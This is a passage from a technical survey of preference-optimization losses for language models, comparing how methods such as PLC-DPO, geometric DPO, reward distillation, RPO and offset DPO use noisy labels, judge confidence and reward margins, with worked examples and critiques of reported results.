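Robust DPO did no better than DPO here, where the data had natural errors and the flip rate was unknown. RE-PO also raised the length-controlled win rate when Cao and colleagues added it to three other losses, although label smoothing did better than RE-PO in two of the six comparisons. On MultiPref, where each of 227 annotators had a separate η, RE-PO raised the win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama.

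The seven-point gain for Mistral required a starting η of 0.9 and an update rate of 0.1. Changing either one reduced the gain to between 1.6 and 4.9 points.

Someone with a calibrated judge could replace η with p for each pair. The log-odds of the target would then be the policy's margin plus the judge's margin, and pairs the judge rates as nearly tied would have almost no gradient at the start of training. Cao and colleagues didn't test this.

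#### PLC-DPO

A label can also be uninformative because neither answer is better. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) adds this case by giving each pair three weights that sum to one, for "clean", "flipped" and "tied". The weights depend only on h, which the method standardizes to z by subtracting a running average over recent pairs and dividing by a running standard deviation. A high z raises the clean weight, a low z raises the flipped weight, and a z near zero favors a tie.

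The loss combines ordinary DPO, DPO with the answers swapped, and a term that pulls h toward zero, in proportion to the three weights. Training uses plain DPO for the first 7% of steps and then blends in the corrected loss, more strongly for pairs where one weight dominates. Unlike RE-PO, this method reverses the direction of the update on a suspicious label. It needs no extra passes through the model, and training took about as long as with DPO.

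Standardizing can make a pair look flipped because its margin is below average, even if the policy agrees with the label. Suppose margins average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the leaning pair's margin h is at its ideal value of 0.85. Its standardized margin z is then −1.15. With the paper's default settings and equal initial weights for the three cases, the weight on the flipped case is 0.94 and the net push is about −0.48, so training would move the policy toward the wrong answer.

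Cho and colleagues compared PLC-DPO with DPO in 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, mostly using a reward model to pick the better answer. PLC-DPO won an average of 60.5% of comparisons against DPO, while RE-PO won 49.2% and so did not improve on DPO. A baseline labeled rDPO came second at 55.5%. They cite length-regularized DPO for this baseline, so it may not be the robust loss described above.

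PLC-DPO's win rate varied widely around the average, from 74.3% on HH Golden and 60.7% on UltraFeedback to 50.6% and 50.2% on two cleaner datasets, Nectar and ORPO-mix. When the researchers reversed 30% of the labels in the two cleaner datasets, its win rates on a smaller set of benchmarks rose to 72.3% and 69.5%. When they replaced 30% of UltraFeedback's pairs with exact ties, it won 68.5%, against 51.6% for RE-PO. Most of the benefit in ordinary data seems to come from correcting for reversed labels. In tests with a small model, removing the flipped case lowered the average win rate from 59.0% to 51.6%, while removing the tied case lowered it only to 57.6%.

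The flipped weight detects wrong labels better in some tests than in others. With 20% of labels reversed, it separated reversed from untouched pairs with an AUROC of 0.73. In another test, which reversed labels on hard pairs, the AUROC was 0.59 at a flip rate of 30% and 0.29 at 5%. At the lower rate, the reversed pairs usually got a smaller flipped weight than the untouched ones.

PLC-DPO, RE-PO and flipping-aware DPO all use the policy's own preferences as evidence that a label is reversed, but the policy learned those preferences from the same labels. These methods can catch a label that conflicts with the pattern in most other labels. But if a judge always favors the longer email, the policy learns to favor it too, and its margin then agrees with the biased labels. Cho and colleagues found that the flipped weight predicted where an independent reward model disagreed with UltraFeedback's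 labels, with an AUROC of 0.78, but this check can't reveal a bias that the reward model shares.

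## Confidence as a weight on each pair

Weighting a pair by the judge's confidence changes how much the pair counts in training but leaves its target at 1, as in ordinary DPO. A soft target instead limits how far training separates the two answers. The usual weight is 2p − 1, the difference between the judge's probabilities for the two answers. It is 0 when the judge has no preference and 1 when the judge is certain. The three example pairs have weights of 0.90, 0.40 and 0.04.

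### Inside or outside the logistic function

The simplest version multiplies the loss by the weight. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, call this Confidence-Weighted Preference Optimization. Applied to DPO, it gives

−(2p − 1) · log σ(h)

Geometric DPO, the method proposed in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, puts the same factor inside the logistic function:

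−log σ((2p − 1) · h)

The name comes from the derivation, which replaces the preferred answer's probability with a geometric average of both answers' probabilities, π(y₁)^p · π(y₂)^(1−p), and the rejected answer's with the same average but the weights swapped. The log of the ratio of the two averages is 2p − 1 times the log of the original ratio, which gives the formula. At p = 0.5 the averages are identical, so there is nothing to learn. The derivation treats the averages' normalizing terms as constants and drops them.

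The push on h is (2p − 1)(1 − σ(h)) for the first loss and (2p − 1)(1 − σ((2p − 1)h)) for the second. At h = 0 both equal (2p − 1)/2, or p − 0.5, which is also conservative DPO's push. The three losses therefore start training in the same direction and with the same emphasis on each pair. They differ later:

| Pair | p | Push at h = 0, all three | Conservative DPO at h = 3 | Confidence-weighted DPO at h = 3 | Geometric DPO at h = 3 |
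|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.95 | 0.45 | −0.003 | 0.043 | 0.057 |
| Leaning | 0.70 | 0.20 | −0.25 | 0.019 | 0.093 |
| Near-tie | 0.52 | 0.02 | −0.43 | 0.002 | 0.019 |

The conservative DPO loss is lowest when h equals the log-odds of p (2.94, 0.85 and 0.08), so training lowers h if it goes higher. The weighted losses keep falling as h grows, so training always pushes h up, only more slowly on doubtful pairs.

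At h = 3, geometric DPO pushes harder on the leaning pair than on the clear one. Its push on the leaning pair is about twice that of ordinary DPO, which is 0.047. The factor inside the logistic function shrinks the margin the loss uses, so the push fades more slowly. It falls to a tenth of its starting value at h = 3.3 for the clear pair, 7.4 for the leaning pair and 74 for the near-tie. In effect, geometric DPO is ordinary DPO with a separate beta for each pair, β(2p − 1). If each margin followed its own push, the leaning pair would overtake the clear pair at about h = 3.2. The near-tie would be at about 0.5 by then, while ordinary DPO would have taken it to 3.1. Confidence-weighted DPO never reverses the order of the pairs in this way.

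Whether near-ties should hold h in place is disputed. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* treats conservative DPO's pull on them as a flaw, because two answers being equally good is no reason to keep their probabilities in balance. But a near-tie also carries information. If the two emails differ mainly in length, a p of 0.52 is evidence that length hardly matters, which could help correct a policy that has learned to favor long answers from other pairs.

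### Results for geometric DPO

The experiments trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, on pairs labeled by the much larger PaLM 2-L. Three datasets were the rebuilt versions of TL;DR, Helpful and Harmless. The other three came from Plasma Plan, the collection of everyday plans: the full set, a "Skewed" set without labels of 0.8 or above, and a "Stairs" set in which pairs become rarer as confidence rises. Ordinary DPO used hard labels made by thresholding the same p, so it had the same winners and lacked only the confidence. PaLM 2-L then compared each trained model's answers with GPT-4's. The table shows how often it preferred the trained model's:

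| Dataset | Before training | DPO | Conservative DPO | Geometric DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 3.8% | 4.0% | 3.8% | 4.7% |
| Helpful | 5.7% | 16.2% | 16.1% | 19.8% |
| Harmless | 31.5% | 41.0% | 39.5% | 43.3% |
| Plasma Plan | 24.5% | 66.2% | 35.7% | 72.4% |
| Plasma Plan, Skewed | 24.5% | 67.6% | 44.6% | 72.4% |
| Plasma Plan, Stairs | 24.5% | 65.9% | 46.2% | 68.9% |

Geometric DPO won on all six datasets, with the largest gains on plans, where moderate labels are common. Its lead over DPO is modest, though, and depends on how it is measured. On Plasma Plan, the lead is 6.2 points when counting wins but only 1.6 points (55.9% to 54.3%) when averaging the judge's probabilities, so many of the additional wins were probably narrow. On the original TL;DR pairs, DPO did slightly better than geometric DPO against GPT-4 (6.7% to 6.4%).

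There is also a geometric version of IPO, which multiplies the squared loss by (2p − 1)² and keeps IPO's target of 0.5 for every pair. Literally substituting the geometric averages into IPO would instead make the target larger as the judge became less sure, up to h = 12.5 for the two emails. On Harmless, the geometric version raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 43.4% for IPO to 51.9%. The choice of base loss often mattered more than the use of confidence. On Plasma Plan, all three versions of IPO stayed below 32%, less than half of what DPO reached with hard labels.

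In a sweep of β from 0.1 to 0.5 on Plasma Plan, geometric DPO did best at 0.3 and ordinary DPO at 0.1. At those settings, the clear pair starts with 2.7 times the gradient it has in ordinary DPO, the leaning pair with 1.2 times and the near-tie with about an eighth. The two methods give a pair the same initial gradient at p = 2/3. The paper describes this weighting as implicit filtering because it amplifies reliable pairs and nearly removes doubtful ones without a cutoff.

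Finally, the researchers tried online training, in which the policy kept generating new pairs of plans. In one version, p came from a reward model the same size as the policy. In the other, p was the policy's own preference, σ(h). Geometric DPO did best in both. Ordinary DPO, which turned even weak preferences into hard labels, did especially badly with the policy's own preferences.

### Better predictions, weaker answers

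Conservative DPO's result on Plasma Plan was barely half of ordinary DPO's, which is surprising because conservative DPO's loss fits the judge's labels so directly. It fit them well enough to have the highest average accuracy when the researchers used each trained policy to predict which of two plans the judge would prefer. Ordinary DPO was right on 94.0% of pairs like those in training, which set a human plan against one from PaLM 2-L. Its accuracy fell to 61.6% when a GPT-4 plan replaced the human one, and to 66.3% with a GPT-3.5 plan. Geometric DPO lost less accuracy than ordinary DPO on these unfamiliar pairs.

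The paper's explanation is an objective mismatch, in which training rewards accurate preference probabilities but the policy is judged on its most likely answer. A small simulation illustrates this with 100 possible actions, across which reward rises or falls linearly. The training data cluster around the 20th and 70th actions, and the preferences come from the Bradley-Terry model. The researchers fitted a reward function with each loss, then multiplied the data distribution by e^(fitted reward) to get a policy. Conservative DPO's policy followed the data closely and peaked in a low-reward region, while the other two losses moved probability toward high-reward actions.

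This simulation supports a narrower conclusion than the paper draws. A policy built this way from the true reward is the RLHF optimum at β = 1. Its peak stays in the wrong place because the reward is too small to outweigh the density of the data. Exaggerating the reward moves the peak, but lowering β would also move it and would keep the preference probabilities accurate. In the language-model experiments, conservative DPO used the same β as ordinary DPO, and the paper reports no sweep of β for it. Conservative DPO may therefore have done poorly because it stopped too early at that β.

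A later experiment found the same pattern with a different judge. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback pairs after reversing 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels at random. They measured how well each policy predicted clean labels, and how often a reward model preferred its answers to those of a policy trained by DPO on clean labels. These are averages over the three reversal rates:

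| Training | Accuracy on clean labels | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative DPO | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| DPO | 65.2% | 40.7% |
| Robust DPO | 64.6% | 45.3% |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 63.0% | 54.1% |
| PLC-DPO | 62.4% | 54.0% |

The two orders are almost exactly opposite, so accuracy on held-out preferences is a poor way to choose between losses. The cause remains unclear, because the runs all used the same beta (0.01) and conservative DPO again has the lowest targets.

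The evidence for geometric DPO has other limits. PaLM 2-L labeled the training pairs, chose the best of each run's last four checkpoints and scored the final answers. For the plans, where the gains were largest, it labeled and scored with the same prompt, which asked for complete and informative plans and so may favor long ones. Plan length can differ between methods. In the paper's examples, ordinary DPO's plan for gathering dirty laundry has six steps and conservative DPO's has three. People agreed with PaLM 2-L on 81.3% of 861 comparisons between its own plans and GPT-3.5's, but they didn't compare the trained policies. The researchers report statistically significant gains, but with one run per setting they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

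### Weighting the labels of a very small judge

Afzali and colleagues tested confidence weighting with judges far smaller than the policies they trained. They took OPT-125M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, which have 125 million and 500 million parameters, and replaced each model's last layer with one that outputs a score. They trained each judge on 30% of a dataset's human labels with the Bradley-Terry loss, then used it to label the remaining pairs. On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, these judges agreed with the human labels on only 63% to 69% of pairs. Increasing the judge's size from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters raised average accuracy across three datasets only from 62.5% to 65.7%.

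The idea for weighting came from an experiment with filtering, which drops every pair below a confidence cutoff. A 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained on the judge's most confident 30% of pairs scored 70.0% on average, compared with 66.7% when trained on all the judge's labels and 65.7% when trained on human labels for the same pairs. The score is the share of prompts on which a separate reward model rates the trained policy's answer above the answer from the model before preference training.

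Weighting did better than filtering in all six comparisons. The last column below shows ordinary DPO on the full dataset with human labels, including the 30% used to train the judge:

| Policy | Data | Most confident 30% | Weighted by 2p − 1 | All human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | Harmless | 72.3% | 72.9% | 69.2% |
| | Helpful | 70.1% | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| | Both | 67.7% | 69.9% | 71.9% |
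| | TL;DR | – | 59.5% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmless | 70.6% | 72.0% | 65.7% |
| | Helpful | 58.7% | 70.8% | 58.5% |
| | Both | 71.3% | 75.2% | 72.7% |
| | TL;DR | – | 64.4% | 63.4% |

Weighting beats filtering by an average of 3.8 points, but the lead falls to 2.1 without the Qwen policy on Helpful, where filtering did unusually badly. Weighting also has the practical advantage of not needing a cutoff. The best cutoff varied between datasets, and one that is too strict leaves too little data.

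Weighted training beat training on the full set of human labels in seven of eight cases. The exception is OPT-1.3B on the combined data, where human labels were two points better. The paper's best-known claim, that 20% of the human labels can outperform all of them, is based on a difference of 0.6 points (70.3% against 69.7%).

Differences that small are weak evidence, because each result comes from a single training run and scores usually varied by one to five points when the researchers split the test set into three parts. The baseline scores also differ between tables. OPT-1.3B trained on human labels for the combined data, without the judge's 30%, scores 71.5% in one table and 64.4% in another. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures are 71.1% and 61.8%. The filtering results appear alongside the lower figures, so a change in setup may account for some of the gap between filtering and weighting.

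The starting models also differed, because before preference training each policy learned to imitate the answers that its own labels marked as better. If the researchers scored each policy against its own starting model, a weak one would make the improvement look larger.

With larger policies (13 and 14 billion parameters) and three base losses (DPO, IPO and robust DPO), the weighted version had a higher average than training on human labels in all six combinations, whether the reward model or GPT-4 chose the winner. This consistency makes a real benefit likely, even though each run is noisy. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weight, because the labels changed too.

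The researchers also tried other weights with the Qwen models. The weight 2p − 1 averaged 72.7%, and p itself averaged 69.4%. With p as the weight, the email pair would still count more than half as much as the Canberra and Sydney pair (0.52 against 0.95). Using the judge margin, capped at 1, reduces the email pair's weight to 0.08 but gave only 68.4%, possibly because every pair with p above 0.73 gets the full weight of 1.

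Afzali and colleagues call their weight "well-calibrated", but their only stated reason is that it lies between 0 and 1. They didn't compare it with how often people agreed with the judge at each level of confidence. Their examples suggest that the judge is overconfident. Of four high-confidence disagreements with human labels, two had weights of 0.9995 or more, which correspond to p above 0.9997. A calibrated judge would be wrong less than once in 4,000 pairs at that level, so such cases should rarely appear in a small sample of disagreements.

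Weighting also depends on the judge scoring answers similar to those it was trained on. When a 3-billion-parameter policy generated new answers during training and the small judge scored them, the policy reached 55.1% on the combined data and 46.2% on TL;DR, where it did worse than its starting model. With a purpose-built reward model and ordinary online DPO, the policy reached 85.3% and 66.9%. The judge had been trained on a fixed set of answers, and the policy's new answers differed from them.

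### Weights that don't come from a judge's preference

A pair's weight can also reflect how uncertain the answers themselves are. In *TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026), a model breaks each answer into a small graph of claims and the links that support them, three times with slight variations. An answer's uncertainty u is high when its graphs differ or when a checker is unsure whether the claims are true. The pair's weight is 1.2/(1 + u), where u is the average for the two answers, and the result is kept between 0.05 and 1. The method also adds a reward for accurate, well-supported reasoning to the margin inside the logistic function.

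On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the parts contributed very differently:

| Version | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| DPO | 58.7% |
| Weight only | 58.9% |
| Reward only | 60.3% |
| Weight and reward | 62.8% |

The weight had almost no effect by itself, but added 2.5 points when combined with the reward. One reason it had so little effect alone may be that u doesn't measure how close the comparison is. Choosing between a sound proof and a muddled one is easy, yet the muddled proof lowers the pair's weight. The weights were also mild, with a median of about 0.7. When the researchers reversed 20% of the labels, the full method kept 89% of its original score and DPO kept 81%, but this test didn't separate the weight's effect from the reward's.

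Abas and colleagues warn against computing weights from the policy during training, because pairs the policy already favors then get larger weights, which makes the policy favor them more. They recommend computing the weights from a frozen or delayed copy of the model and monitoring whether the weights become more correlated with the policy's confidence.

Reliability-weighted DPO runs that risk. Like ROPO, it bases each pair's weight on the policy's own margin. It uses the flipping-aware DPO loss but replaces 1 − ε with a separate reliability w for each pair. At w = 1 this is ordinary DPO, at 0.5 the label has no effect, and at 0 the loss treats the label as reversed. A penalty on low values keeps w at exactly 1 unless the policy contradicts the label strongly enough. Luo and colleagues divide each margin by a measure of how widely margins vary, and lower w only if the result is below −0.85.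 PLC-DPO subtracts the average margin first, but they don't, so the leaning pair at h = 0.85 would keep its full weight. With the settings used for the language model, w never falls below 0.54, so the method can nearly ignore a label but not reverse it.

With 30% of labels reversed, the policy's answers beat those of DPO trained on clean labels 55.1% of the time, compared with 54.0% for PLC-DPO and 34.5% for ordinary DPO. But the weights were not very good at finding the reversed labels. They flagged about 30% of the reversed labels and 11% to 13% of the correct ones, so even at the highest reversal rate only half the flagged pairs were wrong.

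The win rate also didn't fall as errors increased. It was 52.8% with no reversed labels and 55.1% with 30% reversed, a rise within the variation between runs, while accuracy on clean labels dropped from 65.1% to 61.2%. Finding and discounting wrong labels therefore can't explain all of the gain. Part of it may come from the feedback that Abas and colleagues describe, because discounting pairs that contradict the policy lets it move further in the direction it already favors. A judge's p avoids this feedback if it is fixed before training.

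## Reward margins as targets: distillation and offsets

A reward model's p comes from the judge margin, m, which is the difference between its two scores. A loss can also use m directly. In Bradley-Terry units, m is 2.94 for the clear pair, 0.85 for the leaning pair and 0.08 for the near-tie.

### Matching the margin

Fisch and colleagues proposed training the policy until its implicit margin h equals the judge margin. They call this reward model distillation, and the loss for each pair is

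(m − h)²

The loss doesn't require a label for which answer won, because swapping the two answers reverses the sign of both m and h. Training can therefore use any two answers the judge can score, even if nobody has compared them. The judge scores each answer once, before training, and it can be much larger than the policy.

Two other methods from 2024, developed independently, use the same regression. REBEL applies it to answers the policy generates during training, and value-based calibration applies it to a fixed dataset.

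Fisch and colleagues prove that distillation can replace reinforcement learning if the reference model gives every possible answer nonzero probability, the training data can include every pair of answers to every prompt, and all rewards are finite. Under these conditions, any policy that minimizes the distillation loss also maximizes the RLHF objective, which is the average reward minus β times the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

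The proof starts from the exact solution to the RLHF objective that DPO also uses. This policy's implicit margin equals the reward difference on every pair, so its distillation loss is zero. Any other minimizer must also have zero loss on every pair, so it gives any two answers the same probability ratio. Since probabilities sum to one, the two policies are identical. The proof doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model, and the reward can come from any source.

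Real datasets cover only a tiny part of the possible answers, so the last step of the proof fails. For example, suppose β = 1 and a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 under the reference model. The data contain only the pair A and B, and the judge prefers A at odds of 3 to 1. A policy with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 has zero loss, but so does one with 0.03, 0.01 and 0.96, even if C is a terrible answer. Distillation therefore has the same gap that Asadi and colleagues found in soft targets, and it can still make both answers in a pair less likely.

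In the example, adding a pair that compares C with A or B would determine all three probabilities, because reward differences are additive. This suggests scoring more answers per prompt. In one experiment, described below, going from two answers to four did not significantly improve results, but four is still very few compared with the number of answers a language model could write.

### The same optimum with a different penalty

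If p = σ(m), conservative DPO's push on h, p − σ(h), is zero when h = m. On any single pair, it therefore has the same optimum as distillation. The losses differ in how hard they push when h is anywhere else. Using half the squared gap as the distillation loss makes its push simply m − h:

| Pair | p | Distillation, h = 0 | Conservative DPO, h = 0 | Distillation, h one unit too high | Conservative DPO, h one unit too high |
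|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.02 | −1 | −0.23 |
| Leaning | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.20 | −1 | −0.16 |
| Clear | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.45 | −1 | −0.03 |
| Very clear | 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.49 | −1 | −0.006 |
| Saturated | 0.9999 | 9.21 | 0.50 | −1 | −0.00006 |

Conservative DPO measures errors in probability, so it treats the last two rows almost the same. Distillation measures them in log-odds, where 0.9999 is twice as far from a tie as 0.99. At β = 0.1, matching a label of 0.99 requires making answer 1 about 10^20 times more likely relative to answer 2, and matching a label of 0.9999 requires making it about 10^40 times more likely.

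A few saturated labels can therefore dominate a batch. Suppose 31 of 32 pairs are like the leaning pair and the last has a label of 0.99. Under distillation, that last pair accounts for 15% of the total push and 49% of the loss at the start of training. With a label of 0.9999, its shares rise to 26% and 79%. Under conservative DPO, its share of the push is about 7% with either label.

A few hundred labeled pairs can't distinguish a judge that is right 99.9% of the time from one that is right 99.99% of the time, because the second is wrong only once in 10,000 pairs. Judges that reason before their verdict often produce confidences this close to 1, and a unanimous vote of ten gives p = 1 and an infinite target. Distillation is therefore better suited to reward-model scores than to the probabilities of a prompted judge. If only probabilities are available, capping p at 0.99 limits the target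 to 4.6.

The losses also reach different compromises when labels conflict. If one judge assigns a pair a preference probability of 0.9999 and another assigns it 0.52, distillation averages the margins and stops at h = 4.6, a probability of 0.99. Conservative DPO averages the probabilities and stops at 0.76. Under distillation, one extreme label can therefore override an uncertain one. The same happens when the policy can't distinguish two similar pairs with very different labels.

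Fisch and colleagues compared distillation with DPO on Anthropic's Helpfulness data. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a large Google model, judged the answers:

| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled DPO against the starting model | 65.6% | 1.0% | 33.3% |
| DPO against the starting model | 64.2% | 1.0% | 34.8% |
| Distilled DPO against DPO | 48.2% | 3.6% | 48.2% |

The 1.4-point lead disappeared in a direct comparison of the two policies. One likely reason is that the paper's recommended recipe trains the reward model on the same preferences that DPO uses, so distillation adds no new information about which answers are better and mainly prevents overfitting. A judge trained on other data could add new information. Distillation had a clearer advantage when the training preferences contained a misleading pattern in answer length.

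### Soft targets made from scores

Turning the score difference back into a probability avoids the extreme pushes of the squared loss. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, set the target to

p = σ(γ · score gap)

and train with the same cross-entropy loss as conservative DPO. The constant γ sets how much confidence one point of score is worth. At γ = 0 every pair is a tie, and as γ grows the targets approach hard labels.

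Reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), which NVIDIA developed for its Nemotron models, reaches the same place by another route. It minimizes a distance between h and η · m, where η is a scaling constant. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With p = σ(η · m), the loss is

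p · log(p / σ(h)) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p) / σ(−h))

This loss equals conservative DPO's loss minus a term that depends only on p, so the two have the same gradients. Margin matching and this version of RPO are therefore the same method with different names for the constant. RPO's loss has the small practical advantage of falling to zero when the policy matches the judge. RPO becomes distillation when it uses a squared distance instead.

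Kim and colleagues compared using one constant target with using a separate target for each pair, a comparison missing from the work on label smoothing. They trained Gemma-7B on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had scored each answer from 1 to 10, and tested the results on MT-Bench, which also uses a ten-point scale. Margin matching scored 7.53, ordinary DPO scored 7.40, and conservative DPO scored 7.12 with a constant ε of either 0.1 or 0.2.

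Those differences are hard to trust. When the researchers removed the 6% of pairs with tied scores, DPO's result fell from 7.40 to 6.93. Removing a few uninformative pairs shouldn't lower the score that much, so a lead of 0.13 could easily be noise. They also reported whichever checkpoint scored best on MT-Bench itself.

The gain was larger on SHP, a dataset of Reddit answers rated by net votes. DPO lowered Gemma-7B's score from 6.84 to 6.49, while margin matching raised it to 7.23. Many SHP pairs are close to ties, but hard labels don't record this. In one example, two answers to a question about the film *Terminator* had 142 and 140 votes. The DPO model gave the first a preference of 0.96, and the margin-matching model gave it 0.69. With the γ of 0.3 used for the 7B model, the target for a two-vote gap would be 0.65.

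The Nemotron report describes RPO at a much larger scale. After supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the 340-billion-parameter model went through three rounds of RPO on 300,000 pairs, each using the previous round's model as both its starting point and its reference model. The team fixed η at 1 and tuned β between 0.001 and 1. The three rounds raised accuracy on GSM8K math problems from 88.5% to 92.3% and the strictest IFEval score from 61.7% to 79.9%, with most of the IFEval gain in the first round. But RPO also came with looser filtering of the pairs and a new starting point, so readers can't tell from the report's figures what another round of DPO would have achieved.

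### A test with a perfect judge

A later NVIDIA study isolated the effect of the loss. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, treated one reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, as the truth. It scored the training answers and also evaluated the trained policies, so its margins were correct by definition. For each of 120,000 prompts, the researchers sampled several answers and paired the best with a random one. They tuned each loss separately. The table shows how often the trained policy's answers beat the starting model's, on new prompts from the training source and on AlpacaEval:

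| Loss | 8B, same source | 8B, AlpacaEval | 70B, same source | 70B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, hard labels | 70.5% | 71.6% | 81.7% | 82.2% |
| RPO, cross-entropy | 69.1% | 72.8% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| RPO, squared | 63.3% | 62.8% | 72.1% | 73.7% |

With two answers per prompt, the squared version is exactly the distillation loss. It scored 7 to 10 points below DPO in all four columns. The 8B figures are averages of three runs and vary by about two points at most, so this gap isn't noise. The cross-entropy version did about as well as DPO on the 8B model and slightly worse on the 70B model, where each figure comes from a single run.

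Knowing exactly how much better each answer was didn't help, which is discouraging for using margins as targets. The way the researchers built the pairs may explain part of this result. Choosing the best of several answers makes near-ties rarer, and those are the pairs where a hard label misleads most.

The experiment also doesn't show why the squared loss did worse. Large margins may have dominated training, as in the example with saturated labels. But the cross-entropy loss also had an extra constant to tune, η, for which Sun and colleagues tried values from 1 to 100. At high values, RPO turns into DPO. At η = 100, a score gap of 0.05 already gives a soft label of 0.993. The search could therefore have selected nearly hard labels, which wasn't possible with the squared loss.

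The result helps explain why conservative DPO performed poorly on PaLM 2-L's labels in earlier experiments. Soft targets roughly matched DPO here when the scale and β were both tuned, which fits the explanation that conservative DPO had stopped too early in those experiments.

### Requiring a minimum gap

A margin can also serve as a threshold. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtract an offset Δ from the implicit margin:

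−log σ(h − Δ), where Δ = α · f(score gap)

The function f increases with the score gap, and the constant α scales the offset. At α = 0 the loss is ordinary DPO. The threshold is soft, since the push is still 0.5 at h = Δ and fades as h rises further but never reaches zero. As in DPO, no finite h minimizes the loss on a pair with a single hard label.

If the offset is the judge margin, the push at h = 0 equals p, which is 0.95, 0.70 and 0.52 for the three pairs. Ordinary DPO's push is 0.50 on all three, so this version pushes harder on every pair, by a lot on the clear pair and only slightly on the two nearly identical emails.

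Amini and colleagues used the logarithm of the score gap instead, which behaves quite differently. Writing d for the gap and setting α = 1, the loss becomes

log(1 + d · e^(−h))

In practice, the logarithmic offset works much like a confidence weight. At h = 0, the gradient of the loss with respect to h has magnitude d/(1 + d), where d is the score gap. Gaps of 2.94, 0.85 and 0.08 give 0.75, 0.46 and 0.07, so near-ties count for little. For large h, the loss is close to d · e^(−h), which is ordinary DPO's loss multiplied by the score gap. The offset is negative whenever d is below 1, so a close pair can meet its target margin even when the policy ranks it slightly the wrong way.

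When Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive movie reviews, policies with the logarithmic offset reached a high average reward (about 0.8) at a divergence of 0.4 from the starting model, compared with about 1 when the offset was the plain score gap. Raising α increased the reward but moved the policy further from the starting model.

In their summarization test, human ratings on a seven-point scale supplied the scores. The offset was the logarithm of the gap between two scores, so pairs one point apart had no offset and received plain DPO, while pairs six points apart, the largest possible gap, had an offset of 1.8. GPT-4 then compared summaries from the two methods for 100 posts at each of five sampling temperatures. The offset version won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the time. Each figure has a standard error of about five points, so only the 62% stands out from an even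 split.

The offset seemed to help more when there was less data. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO barely reduced the toxicity of a 2.7-billion-parameter model, while the offset version cut it almost in half. With 10,000 pairs, DPO did nearly as well as the offset version.

#### Adding ratings to preferences

Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, derive an offset loss from the RLHF objective. They assume that the policy should earn two rewards, the unknown one behind the preference labels and a known rating, which has a weight of β/β₁. Going through DPO's derivation with this sum gives

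−log σ(h − (β/β₁) · m)

A smaller β₁ means more trust in the ratings. They call this loss RDPO.

Adding the rewards counts the same evidence twice if the labels and ratings measure the same thing. Suppose readers split 70 to 30 on the leaning pair, the data contain many of their labels, and the rating gap is accurate at 0.85. With β₁ = β, the labels balance when h − 0.85 = 0.85, so the policy stops at h = 1.69, which is a preference of 0.84 instead of the readers' 0.70. Distillation tries to match the judge's confidence, but this method deliberately exceeds it.

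Their other loss, ML-RDPO, adds DPO and distillation together:

−log σ(h) + (m − h)² / (2V)

V is the variance of the error in the rating gap, so noisier ratings count less. The squared term gives the loss a minimum at a finite h, even with one hard label per pair. At V = 1, the minima for the three example pairs are at h = 2.99, 1.10 and 0.47. The hard label barely affects the clear pair but moves the near-tie well past its judge margin of 0.08. The derivation assumes that the label and the rating gap are independent given the answers. That assumption fails when the label only records which answer the judge rated higher.

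Viano and colleagues also prove that accurate ratings can make learning much faster. The known bounds on how much data DPO needs grow with e^(4R), where R is the largest possible reward, so raising R by 1 multiplies them by about 55. Hard labels carry little information about large margins, because a response preferred 99% of the time gets almost the same labels as one preferred 99.99% of the time. A rating gives the margin directly, though the benefit shrinks as the ratings become less accurate.

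In Viano and colleagues' experiments, RDPO had the highest average win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. ML-RDPO came second, and both beat DPO, IPO, distilled DPO and RPO. The averages cover three starting models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Viano and colleagues tried five values each of β₁ and V on one of these models and used the chosen values for the other two, so the results don't depend on tuning each model separately.

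RDPO's success and distillation's weaker results are consistent with the comparison of confidence weights, where policies that reproduced the judge's probabilities most accurately wrote weaker answers than policies that exaggerated them. An offset uses the judge's margin but lets the policy's margin exceed it. No experiment has yet compared offsets with well-tuned soft targets under a perfect judge, as Sun and colleagues compared the other losses.

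### Choosing the scale

Adding the same number to both scores changes none of these losses, but the scale of the scores affects all of them. Raw scores can have an unsuitable scale, as in SHP, where a quarter of the pairs that Kim and colleagues trained on had vote gaps between 27 and about 43,000. At γ = 0.3, a gap of 27 already gives a soft label of 0.9997, so these labels were effectively hard. Cross-entropy tolerates such large gaps because its gradient with respect to h never exceeds 1 in magnitude. Distillation with the same scale would have set a target of about h = 12,900 for the largest gap.

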